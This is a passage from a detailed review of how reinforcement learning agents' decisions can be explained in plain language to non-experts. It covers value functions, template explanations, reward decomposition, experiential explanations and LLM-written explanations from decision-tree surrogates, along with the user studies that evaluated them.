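# Natural Language Explanations from Reinforcement Learning Agents for Non-Technical Users

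## Reinforcement learning agents and what it means to explain them in words

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and reward. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for each result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher scores. Engineers have trained agents this way to play Go and Atari games, steer robots and propose medical treatments, and AI companies use the same family of methods to train language models. Training usually produces a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision from those weights.

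Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to give reasons for what an agent does. Some of their methods produce pictures or diagrams, while others produce ordinary sentences, which suit people with no training in machine learning. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) cites research suggesting that people prefer text to graphics whatever their expertise, and that text can lead them to rely too much on an AI system.

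### States, rewards and values

In an invented example, a rescue robot searching a damaged hospital reaches a junction where it can go east or west. Its *state* is the information it has at that moment, which consists of its position on the map, the readings from its heat camera and laser scanner, and the rooms it has already searched. Its *actions* are the moves it can make. After each move it receives a *reward*, a number set by a rule its designers wrote. The reward is positive for reaching a survivor, negative for damage to itself, and zero for most moves. The robot gets only the consequences of the moves it has tried, often after a delay, and nobody tells it which move was correct.

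The *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total of all rewards to come, known as the return, in which later rewards usually count for a little less than early ones:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The *action value*, or Q-value, of a move is the return the agent expects if it makes that move now and follows its policy from then on. At the junction, the robot's action value for going east is 4 and for going west 1.5. Its policy takes the move with the highest value, so it goes east. (Some agents learn their policy directly, as a set of probabilities over the possible actions, and keep no such pair of numbers.)

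The 4 is an action value, not a reward. The step east may earn nothing, and the 4 covers all the reward the robot expects to follow from it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls, and a careless explanation can leave its reader with the same confusion.

### Why the policy holds no sentence

It helps to see where a number like 4 comes from. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule by which Q-learning, a standard training method, corrects its estimates:

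Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this rule, s is the state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next state and a′ any action the agent could take there. The learning rate α sets how far one new experience shifts the old estimate. Suppose that early in training the robot's estimated value for going east is 2, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. It goes east, receives no reward, and reaches a corridor where its best move has a value of 4. The new estimate from this step is 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the rule moves the old estimate halfway there, to 2.8. After thousands of these updates, the estimate settles at 4.

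Events along the way, such as finding a warm body behind a door or a floor giving way, affect the value but cannot be recovered from it. Discounting aside, a guaranteed reward of 4 and a 40 percent chance of a reward of 10 produce the same value. A neural network adds an obstacle because it does not store a list of values. It computes a value for each state it receives, using the same weights for every state.

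*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a user expects an agent to go up around a wall, which looks like the shorter route, but the agent goes down. The policy supplies one correct explanation, that going down has the higher expected value, but the user can do very little with it. A more useful explanation is that the way up passes close to some stairs, where the agent might fall. The user then knows why the agent avoided that route and could block off the stairs. The policy alone can't provide this explanation because it contains no mention of stairs.

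Showing people an agent's numerical rewards and costs is a poor substitute for a verbal explanation. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to convey these numbers directly were overwhelming and unintuitive for complex policies and environments.

### Why delayed reward makes the question harder

A program that classifies loan applications makes one decision from one input. If it refuses a loan, the reason lies in the application, and a good explanation can name the applicant's income or debts. The reason for a reinforcement learning agent's action may lie outside its current position. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) illustrates this with a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour, while squares of ice carry a small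 risk of a large penalty. The agent might move right because it picked up the blue key earlier, because the blue lock lies further on, or because its policy favours speed over safety and the short route crosses the ice. A description of the agent's current square would omit all of these reasons.

A simple network chooses an action from the current state alone. The past matters only as far as the state records it (a key in hand, a list of searched rooms), and the future only through estimates learned in training. One could therefore treat each action as a classification of the current state, and methods built for classifiers do run on agents with little change. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) grants that a single step resembles a single classification, but attributes the difference to the chain of steps and the goal they serve. That seems right, because a person who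 asks why the robot went east usually wants to know what the move was for. An answer confined to the current state could describe the computation accurately and still not address that question.

The person often also wants to know why the robot did not go west. The explainer then has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the robot had gone west. Little research explains whole sequences of actions. Saulières's survey includes 176 works that explain a policy in general, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences.

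### Who or what writes the text

Since the policy contains no sentences, something has to write them, and there are three arrangements for doing so.

One way to produce an explanation is to build the text from the agent's own numbers. Typically, a programmer writes a sentence with gaps, and the software fills them in. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a statement that one action has an 85% probability of success and another 38%. The robot's version would be "East, because its expected total is 4, against 1.5 for west." This method's advantage is that the figures come straight from the agent, but the programmer supplies the wording, including the "because". To explain more, designers must have the agent keep more numbers, such as a separate total for each kind of reward.

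Another approach is to have a separate explainer observe the agent and write about it. The result is a post-hoc explanation, one whose writer took no part in the decision. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) work only from recorded states and actions. They fit a simple set of decision rules to the record and have a language model turn the relevant rules into prose. One of their three test settings is also a search and rescue task. In one case, an engineer robot moves east, which fits equally well with clearing rubble as soon as it turns up or visiting every unexplored room first. The explainer can't tell from that move alone which strategy the robot is following, so it has to work it out from the rest of the robot's behaviour.

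A fluent writer can also fill the gap with something likely. Milani and colleagues warn against this in explainers trained on reasons that people wrote, since readers may come to trust an agent because of text that has no connection to its decision process. Zhang and colleagues observed in their user studies that laypeople struggle to spot invented facts.

In the remaining arrangement, the agent is a language model that writes a reasoning trace, a passage of text that comes before its answer or action and forms part of the input to it. If the robot ran on such a model, the sentence "the heat reading is stronger to the east" would exist before the move and could help cause it, though it might not. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that such texts reflect real introspection, because a model generates text about itself by the same process as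 any other output, without access to information about that process. They add that asking for reasons may itself alter the decision.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions and asked other models to predict their answers. Predictions improved more with a model's own explanations than with explanations from a different model, even a stronger one. This suggests that the models have some self-knowledge. But the tasks were two-way judgements about subjects such as patients and employees, and none involved a sequence of actions with a delayed reward.

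### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

An explanation can be judged on three separate properties, however it is produced. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the first two. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the decision, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. The third, *simulatability*, is how well someone who has read the explanation can predict what the agent does. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two types of simulation. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the output for a given input with the explanation at hand. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one decision explained and predicts what happens when the input changes.

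The robot shows how much these can differ. Suppose its network receives heat and distance readings and a map position, but no sound or room numbers.

- "East has a value of 4 and west 1.5" is faithful, as far as it goes. A fire officer who sees smoke in the east corridor will not find it convincing, and it is no help in guessing which way the robot will turn at the next junction.
- "The robot heard somebody calling from the east" is plausible, and the officer may well accept it. The robot has no microphone, and anyone who now expects it to turn towards voices will predict wrongly.
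- "The robot heads for even-numbered rooms" has only simulatability. Say that in this hospital the even-numbered rooms are the wards, where the heat readings are strongest. A reader who goes by the sentence will predict the robot's turns very well, even though room numbers never enter the network and the rule is an absurd one for a rescue robot.

A sentence can be right about the building and still be unfaithful. For example, there may be a survivor to the east, but the value of 4 may come mostly from a smoother floor. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same point about explanations in general, which can argue correctly for the right answer and still misdescribe how the model got there.

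Not everyone would accept the even-numbers case as a clean separation. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict behaviour on related inputs, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) cites the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, reject inferring faithfulness from users' success at a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with this system because the better-looking highlights accompany right answers, but the highlights always misrepresent the model.

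Good prediction is evidence of faithfulness to the extent that the test cases separate the stated reason from whatever tends to accompany it. The even-numbers rule works in the robot's hospital, but it would fail at the first junction in a building with the wards on the odd-numbered side. It also matters whether the predictor used the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models stand in for human readers and found signs that the models mostly solved the underlying task from prior knowledge, with explanations making only a small difference. Explanations that help on average can still mislead badly in individual cases. In the results of Mayne and colleagues, between 5 and 15% of explanations left every predictor model with the wrong answer.

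Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Readers cannot judge it from the text alone. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore have to use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on differing assumptions. Plausibility, by contrast, depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson even though a doctor sees the flaw in it.

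### Who the readers are

That doctor is still a non-technical user, which here means someone without training in machine learning. So are passengers, patients and machine operators, and they want explanations for different purposes.

A passenger whose self-driving car takes an unexpected turn mainly wants to *predict* what the car will do next and whether that is safe. Simulatability serves this purpose best. The fire officer who directs the robot also has to predict what it will do, and must *decide whether to rely on it* or take over the controls. A doctor must likewise decide whether to rely on each treatment an agent recommends. A plausible explanation can do harm here, because the doctor needs to recognize bad recommendations, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

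Patients differ because the decision is about them and they may want to contest it. Gajcin and Dusparic read European data protection law as entitling people to an explanation of automated decisions, and they favour explanations that tell a person what would have to change for the outcome to change. A patient contesting a decision needs a faithful explanation, because objecting to a reason that played no part in the decision does not help. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

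Some people want to learn from the agent, as a chess student might from a program that plays better than any teacher. They can perhaps be less strict about whether an explanation describes the agent accurately. An explanation that is true of the game can improve the student's play even if it misdescribes the program, but the student still needs some way to know that it is true of the game.

The research has not followed these purposes very closely. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) object in *ASQ-IT* that existing methods answer questions researchers formulated, not the ones users would ask. Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that fall squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 tested their method in a user study.

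## Building sentences from the agent's own values and predictions

A fire officer who reads "East, because its expected total is 4, against 1.5 for west" learns only that the robot prefers east, which the officer can already see. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* warns that answers drawn from reward alone often amount to little more than a claim that the agent picked the best, fastest or cheapest option. A template, which is a ready-made sentence with gaps, can give more information than that.

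### The conditions for an action

A template can state when the agent takes an action. Hayes and Shah (*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, 2017) built a system that describes a robot's policy and answers questions about it. They applied it to both hand-written controllers and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

In a system of this kind, a programmer writes a list of yes-or-no statements about the robot's situation, called predicates, and a phrase for each. Suppose the rescue robot has three: the heat is stronger to the east, the east corridor is unsearched, and the battery is low. The software sorts the recorded states by whether the robot went east. It finds that the robot went east whenever the heat and corridor statements were both true, regardless of the battery level, and never otherwise. The software therefore drops the battery statement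 and prints "I go east when the heat is stronger to the east and I have not searched the east corridor." Hayes and Shah used the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for shortening logical formulas, which does the same for longer lists of predicates.

The resulting sentence describes the circumstances of a move but not its purpose, and it can include only conditions on the list. If the robot goes east because the floor is smoother and no predicate covers floors, the sentence will include whichever listed condition happens to accompany smooth floors. A list that included "the room number is even" could produce the absurd even-numbers rule.

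*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) extends this approach to teams of robots that act without a central controller, where the order of some tasks is uncertain. Its template uses "must" for conditions that the recorded runs establish and "may" for those whose order remains unclear. For example, task A must come before task C, and task B may have to. The study compared this method with Hayes and Shah's, which was applied to each robot separately and then merged. The 21 participants answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations and rated them higher on all seven scales. The comparison favoured the new method because Hayes and Shah designed theirs for a single robot. In the largest search and rescue setting, the new method also needed only 11 conditions, against 54. But for a warehouse with four robots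 and 19 tasks, it returned 153 conditions, all of them "may" conditions, which is too many for a usable sentence.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts logical rules from an agent's behaviour and measures how often the rules match what the agent does. This method, too, starts from predicates that a user defines.

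### The chance of success

People without technical training are used to hearing about chances. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) proposed that an agent learn its probability of success alongside its action values, with this rule:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

The update rule resembles the Q-learning rule, but it has no discount factor and replaces the reward with a success flag, φ, which is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. It also uses the value of the agent's next action, a′, whereas Q-learning uses the highest value available. Designers often add small extra rewards, called shaping rewards, to guide an agent during training. These make action values hard for a non-expert to interpret, but they don't affect the flag.

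A cheaper method skips the extra learning and converts the action value directly, with R as the total reward for finishing the task:

P ≈ 1 + ½ log₁₀(Q / R), cut off at 0 and 1

If R is 1, an action value of 0.621 becomes 89.7%. This percentage isn't based on a count of successes, although it looks like a probability. Consider an agent that always reaches its goal, earns a reward only there, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Each extra step from the goal multiplies its action value by 0.9, which lowers the reported chance of success by about 2.3 percentage points. Ten steps further back, the agent would report a chance about 23 points lower, and a reader would take this to mean a higher risk of failure even though the agent never fails.

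In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) asked whether people preferred explanations that used probabilities to ones that used action values (Q-values). They recruited 228 people online and analysed responses from 183, excluding those who finished in under five minutes. Each participant saw eight robot actions across four scenarios, from a simple grid to a real humanoid robot. For each action, they read one explanation, chosen at random to contain either a Q-value or a probability, and rated its usefulness from 0 to 10.

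The 84 participants who rated their machine learning expertise at 2 or below out of 10 gave answers that used Q-values an average score of 1.94, and answers that used probabilities 7.56. The 22 who rated their expertise at 8 or above gave them 7.33 and 8.36. Non-experts also slightly preferred answers that compared two actions. When the answers used probabilities, non-experts gave these comparisons 7.88 and answers about one action 7.25.

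The gap among non-experts is too large to dismiss, but the competition was weak. A statement that moving east "has a Q-value of -0.411" means nothing to someone who has never met a Q-value. The participants also only watched and rated, and never had to predict the robot's next move or decide whether to rely on it. Nor could they tell a counted probability from a converted action value, so their ratings are no evidence that the percentages were right. (The significance tests compared each score with the midpoint of the scale, rather than the two kinds of explanation with each other.)

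More recent work has moved on from both the bare percentage and the conversion formula. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants read that a robot expected to succeed "3/5 times, or 60% of the time", together with a likely way for it to fail and its record on a similar task. *VLAConf* (2026), which deals with robots that follow spoken or written instructions, calibrates a raw confidence signal by using a small set of completed runs, labelled as successes or failures, to work out what chance of success the signal corresponds to. A well-calibrated robot succeeds in about 70% of the cases where it reports 70%. The estimate can also change during the task, since a robot often shows signs of failing only once it has begun.

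### Expected consequences

A percentage leaves out what the agent expects to happen. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) answers "why" questions from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities in the environment affect which others, with the reward at the end. The software follows the arrows from the action to the reward and turns that path into a sentence. For the robot, the path might run from turning east to entering the ward corridor, then to a strong heat reading, a survivor and the reward.

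Listing every link in a large graph would overwhelm people, so the method keeps only the first and last links. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) gives an example from a strategy game, where the agent builds supply depots because this will eventually raise its number of marines from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6. To answer a "why not" question, the software builds the same kind of chain for the other action and reports where the two differ.

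In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), the agent learns which situations to expect after each action. Subtracting the expectations for the second-best action from those for the best shows where the two expected futures differ. In blackjack, when the player holds 10 and the dealer shows a 7, the difference shows that taking no more cards is more likely to end in a loss. The method produces pictures, so somebody would still have to turn them into sentences. The pictures were also noticeably fuzzier when the agent was a deep neural network.

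### Splitting the reward by source

*BXRL* (2026) draws on psychology research for the claim that people who ask "why this?" usually mean "why this rather than that?", even when they don't say the second half. A good answer then cites a cause that applies to the action taken but not to the alternative. The robot uses some battery power whichever way it goes, so only a difference in battery use between the two directions could explain why it went east.

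Reward decomposition supplies differences of this kind. The designers divide the reward into named types, and the agent learns a separate action value for each, so that the types add up to the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used these parts to compare two actions. At the robot's junction they look like this:

| Source of reward | East | West | East minus west |
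|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | +6 | +2 | +4 |
| Battery | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Collision risk | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The last column is the full answer to "why east and not west?", and a template could be used to put its three rows into a sentence. Larger systems have more rows. For example, the reward for OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 had over ten parts, including kills, deaths and net worth. To keep explanations short, Juozapaitis and colleagues defined the *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the drawbacks.

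The drawbacks of going east total 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The shortest sufficient explanation lists the advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds 1.5. Survivors alone contribute 4, so that one reason is enough.

The explanation also names the drawbacks that make every listed advantage necessary. The method removes the smallest advantage from the list, totals the rest, and picks the fewest drawbacks that together exceed that total. The robot's list has only one advantage, so the total is zero and any single drawback exceeds it. The method picks the larger drawback, collision risk, and leaves out battery use. The template then prints: "I went east rather than west because my prospects with survivors are better there, and this outweighs the higher risk of collision."

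The second step matters more when the decision is close. Suppose east had advantages of 1 for survivors and 0.8 for mapping new rooms, and drawbacks of 1.2 for collision risk and 0.3 for battery. The drawbacks total 1.5, which survivors alone would not outweigh, but survivors and mapping together total 1.8. Without mapping, the advantage would be only 1, less than the collision risk alone. The explanation would therefore be that survivors and mapping together outweigh the risk of collision.

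"My prospects with survivors are better" is deliberately vague because the 4 in the table is an amount of discounted reward, not a number of people. The robot may expect to find more survivors to the east, the same number sooner, or the same number with greater certainty. The table does not distinguish between these possibilities, so the wording "more survivors" would be unsupported.

### Parts that fail to describe the agent

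The arithmetic also assumes that each part is correct, and some training methods produce parts that are not. In one of them, called HRA, each part learns separately and moves towards

r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

where c is the source of reward. This formula assumes that, after the current move, the agent will do whatever is best for that one source. The robot's survivor value would assume that it carries on into the wards, while its battery value would assume that it stands still. The sum describes a robot that does both.

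Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent this way in a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. When it stood directly below the treasure, it walked into a wall repeatedly until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, while walking into the wall kept both rewards available. The gold part of the agent's prediction therefore still included reaching the gold later, and the treasure part still included getting the treasure.

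They fixed this by finding the next action with the highest total, a⁺, and moving every part towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺), so that all the parts describe the same future behaviour. They proved that this rule reaches the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. In their experiments with neural networks, the learned parts came very close to the true ones.

Even with a sound rule, the parts can surprise the agent's designers. In a simulated moon landing, the agent's decisions near the landing pad depended almost entirely on shaping rewards for speed and distance, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. An accurate template would have produced a sentence saying that the agent fired its engine to slow down, with no mention of a crash. The HRA version also assigned large positive values to sources that could only bring penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this error to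 the training software.

### Reward bars in front of non-experts

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed people with no training in AI an agent's reward split into its parts. They used bar charts without sentences, so the study can inform what such explanations contain but not how they are worded. Whether charts or text work better is a question for user testing.

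The 124 participants at Oregon State University watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four targets to attack at each of 14 decisions. They predicted each choice and then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing more, and another also saw bars for six sources of reward. A third group saw saliency maps, which are images that highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values, and a fourth saw both the bars and the maps. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

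Only the group with both bars and maps scored significantly higher than the group with neither. Across all groups, participants who saw bars also scored significantly higher than those who did not, while the same comparison for maps fell just short of significance. The bars may therefore have contributed more than the first comparison suggests.

No group got better at making predictions over the session. At three of the decisions, the people with both bars and maps were the least accurate and those with neither were the most accurate. Having both also slowed people down by more than the separate delays from bars and maps combined, and one participant called the material "confusing all around". These results support the idea behind minimal sufficient explanations, although the study did not test them.

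The bars also exposed a fault, which Anderson and colleagues call paranoia. The agent's values included heavy expected losses from harming its own side, yet after training it seemed never to attack a friendly target unless it had no other choice. It had learned those values while still making random moves to explore the game, some of which hit friendly targets. The finished agent no longer made random moves, but its values still allowed for them. Eight participants noticed the fault, all of whom had seen the bars. A sentence built from the same numbers ("I expect to harm my allies later") would report the agent's calculation accurately, which would help someone looking for faults, but it would mislead someone trying to predict the agent's next move.

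The corrected rule of Juozapaitis and colleagues removes this cause by learning the values of the agent's best actions and leaving out the random ones. Saulières notes that several projects have since combined reward decomposition with other material. *Integrating Policy Summaries With Reward Decomposition For Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports significant benefits from both decomposition and summaries of the agent's behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) examines the outcomes of the action the agent did not choose.

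### Experiential Explanations

Reward decomposition requires designers to build the agent in a particular way. Alabdulkarim and colleagues, whose agent went down around a wall to avoid some stairs, leave the agent unchanged and train additional networks, called influence predictors, alongside it. They call the resulting texts Experiential Explanations.

Each source of reward, such as the goal or the stairs, gets its own predictor. During training, the predictor receives a record of the agent's moves but only the rewards from its own source, and the software removes any minus sign:

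U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

In the first experiment, γ was 0.5 and the agent lost 1 point for touching a dangerous object. The predictor for danger should therefore give 1 for the move onto the object, 0.5 for the move before that and 0.25 for the one before that, so it effectively learns how near the danger is.

When a user asks why the agent did not go up, the software simulates the route the agent will take and a second run that starts with the user's suggestion and then lets the agent continue as it normally would. The software averages each predictor's values along each run and drops any predictor whose two averages are similar. For each remaining predictor, it adds a ready-made phrase to the run with the higher average. The designers supply names such as "stairs" and consequences such as "fall down". The answer about the wall is then that going up brings a fear of falling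 down the stairs and that going down feels safer.

The method uses the same formula that sent the treasure hunter into the wall, with a separate maximum for each source. Here the formula can't affect the agent's behaviour, because the predictors don't choose its actions, but it does affect what the sentence can claim. The predictor for the stairs describes an agent that heads straight for them, so a high value shows that the stairs are close, not that this agent would have fallen. "Passes near the stairs" is therefore accurate, but the values don't support "I fear falling". The method also lists influences without weighing them. At the robot's junction, the explanation could include that east is closer to both survivors and collapsed walls, but not which of these determined the robot's choice.

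Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the explanations on 81 people recruited online. Each watched an agent cross a grid to a green square, passing coloured shapes, and one kind of shape was dangerous. Participants predicted three times whether the agent would go up or down. The software set which shape was dangerous only after the first guess, to make that guess wrong, and the researchers counted only the other two. After each guess, participants saw the right answer, either alone or with an Experiential Explanation, a heat map of the agent's values, or the average Q-values of the two routes.

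| Explanation | Useful, according to participants | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 81% | 86% |
| Average Q-values | 48% | 67% |
| Heat map | 32% | 63% |
| None | – | 55% |

With about 20 people in each group, the only statistically significant difference in predictions was between Experiential Explanations and no explanation. Experiential Explanations did significantly better on usefulness than both heat maps and Q-values, and participants rated them highest on average for every quality except trust. Participants had to discover which shape was dangerous. The Experiential Explanation named it ("dangerous blue obstacles"), while the Q-value group read that one route averaged 9.85 and the other 9.69. The study is good evidence that naming the source of a reward helps people, but weaker evidence for this way of finding it.

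The researchers also checked the predictors against the agent's actual moves. Across the whole grid, subtracting the negative influences from the positive ones matched the agent's move 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the same values matched it 76% of the time. The subtraction was more reliable near the things that matter most. It matched the agent's move 83% of the time where at least one influence was strong, and more than 90% of the time where influences were stronger still. These figures are for the predictors, not for the sentences the software writes after averaging and dropping some of them.

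Another experiment used Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, with 15 predictors for achievements such as collecting wood or building a furnace. Over nine runs, the combined predictors differed from the agent's own values by an average of about 3%. One explanation was that the agent had fetched wood from a sparse forest because the denser one would have brought zombies and threatened its health. The paper reports no results from readers for this game. The software is also designed to produce an explanation even when the two routes hardly differ, so a reader could mistake a trivial difference for a reason.

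### Where templates hold up and where they fail

Anyone who doubts a template's sentence can look up the numbers behind it, and the same numbers always produce the same words. A template can report a voice calling from the east only if a programmer has written a phrase about voices. These properties help a patient contesting a decision or an investigator reconstructing one, and they partly explain why engineers still use templates. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a real robot arm used a fixed sentence to name the feature it was uncertain about before asking people for a demonstration. Veronese and colleagues describe a transport planner that translates users' questions into logical formulas, checks them against its search and puts the results into predefined sentences.

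But even when a sentence can be traced to a number, the number may be wrong, as the paranoid agent showed. Somebody also has to choose the vocabulary in advance, including words such as "safer" that imply a judgement.

Some rewards have no natural parts. If the robot received a single reward for completing its mission, there would be no separate survivor and battery values to compare. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the expected reward by time instead. In the Atari game Seaquest, it found that firing at once brought a reward sooner than waiting, with no difference in the long run. A template could turn this comparison into a sentence, but the researchers had to use their own knowledge of the game to add that the agent would probably fire a moment later anyway.

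Templates also make stiff prose, with every contrast worded the same way whether the reader is a fire officer or a patient. The software cannot answer a follow-up question that its programmer did not foresee. Researchers now often use templates as a baseline for testing language models.

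## Using a language model to describe another agent's decisions

A language model can avoid the stiff wording of templates, but what it can truthfully report depends on the material in its prompt. Researchers have drawn this material from a simple model that imitates the agent's policy, from a record of the agent's behaviour, from experiments on the agent, and from inside its network. Most use existing language models without further training, but some train a model specifically to write explanations.

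### A decision tree that imitates the policy

A surrogate is a simple, readable model trained to imitate a policy. Zhang and colleagues use a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. A tree trained only on the states the agent visited becomes unreliable once a mistake takes it to a state the agent never visited. They therefore train the tree with DAgger, which lets the tree act as well, collects the states it reaches, and trains it on the actions the agent would take there. Researchers must be able to run the agent, but they don't have to look inside its network.

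For any one state, a single path of questions through the tree leads to an action. Software turns the path into a list of plain statements, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". One sample path has 32 statements, 27 of which only rule out a robot or rubble in some room. The language model has to infer the strategy that would produce such a list. Its prompt describes the environment, explains what the list means, gives three example explanations by a human expert, and ends with the list and the agent's move. The prompt also states that the agent may not be acting optimally.

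The main test of this method uses the engineer robot whose move east could mean two things. Zhang and colleagues wrote both strategies by hand so that they would know the right answer. The "search" program explores first, and the "rescue" program clears rubble first. The researchers picked moments when both programs would make the same move now but different moves next, and had GPT-4 explain the move from three kinds of material.

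| Material in the prompt | Strategy correct for "search" | Strategy correct for "rescue" |
|---|---|---|
| Tree path | 90% | 90% |
| Sample of the agent's states and actions | 0% | 60% |
| Current observation only | 0% | 70% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the robot was clearing rubble and rescuing people, which was right for one program and wrong for the other. It kept this assumption even when given examples of the "search" program's behaviour, but dropped it when given the tree path, because the path depended on whether rooms were unexplored and not on the visible rubble. A third program walked a fixed route past rubble and victims. GPT-4 recognised this in 80% of cases with the path, 5% with the sample of behaviour and none with the observation alone. A human expert judged 20 explanations for each figure.

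These figures are for the general strategy. In the same ambiguous "search" cases, the path-based explanations named the robot's actual destination only 35% of the time. The system gives no explanation when the tree's move differs from the agent's. The tree matched the "search" program on 83% of the engineer's moves and 88% of the medic's, and the moves it missed may include those that would most puzzle a user.

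Even when the tree picks the same move as the agent, it may do so for a different reason. In the hospital where the wards have even numbers, a tree could predict the robot's turns using room numbers, and GPT-4 would turn that rule into a fluent explanation. Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not describe the agent's real decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose, as when people attribute reasons to their pets to plan around their behavior.

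A large neural network could well be harder to imitate than a short program, and some of the programs were already difficult. The tree matched only 78% of moves in the arcade game Pacman and 75% in a task of walking to a red ball. In a separate comparison for Pacman, another model, GPT-4o, ranked three explanations of each move for correctness. It ranked first the path-based explanation in 32% of cases and the one based only on the current observation in 40%.

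GPT-4 also had to predict the robot's next move from the explanation it had written. In the ambiguous "search" cases, it was right 90% of the time with the path and 5% with the sample of behaviour. But when the "rescue" program was about to complete a goal, it was right only 40% of the time with the path and 75% with the sample. The path contains the rules behind the robot's present move but little about its next goal.

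### How 29 people used the tree-based explanations

The same researchers recruited 29 people, mostly university students. In one task, participants watched an animation of a robot whose strategy they did not know, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation was a language model's account of the tree path, a language model's account of the sample of behaviour, the path as a bare list, or a text written by a human expert.

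Participants predicted significantly better with the tree-based account than with the behaviour-based account, the bare list or no explanation. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the tree-based account and the expert's text, but that comparison rested on 16 cases in which one text led to a right prediction and the other to a wrong one, too few to establish that the two texts are equally good.

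In another task, participants chose the more helpful of two explanations. They clearly preferred the tree-based account to the bare list, but preferred the expert's text to the tree-based account. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, had reported that people liked the generated text at least as much as an expert's. Participants in the later study showed no significant preference between the tree-based and behaviour-based accounts, even though the tree-based ones had helped them predict. In interviews, some admitted that a behaviour-based account did not fit the robot's strategy but said they had still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other robot.

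Participants also marked any statement they thought was false. Their marks had no significant relation to the statements that were false, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. The study was small for such a firm conclusion. The odds of a mark were 1.6 times as high when an explanation contained a false statement, but the standard error is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.25 to 10. Still, the study shows that nobody should count on readers to catch these errors.

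False statements did not significantly lower the accuracy of people's predictions either. An explanation can presumably describe the strategy correctly but get a detail wrong, such as which room holds a victim. That error would have little effect on predictions of the robot's next turn, but it could lead rescuers to send a stretcher to the wrong room.

### Records of what the agent did

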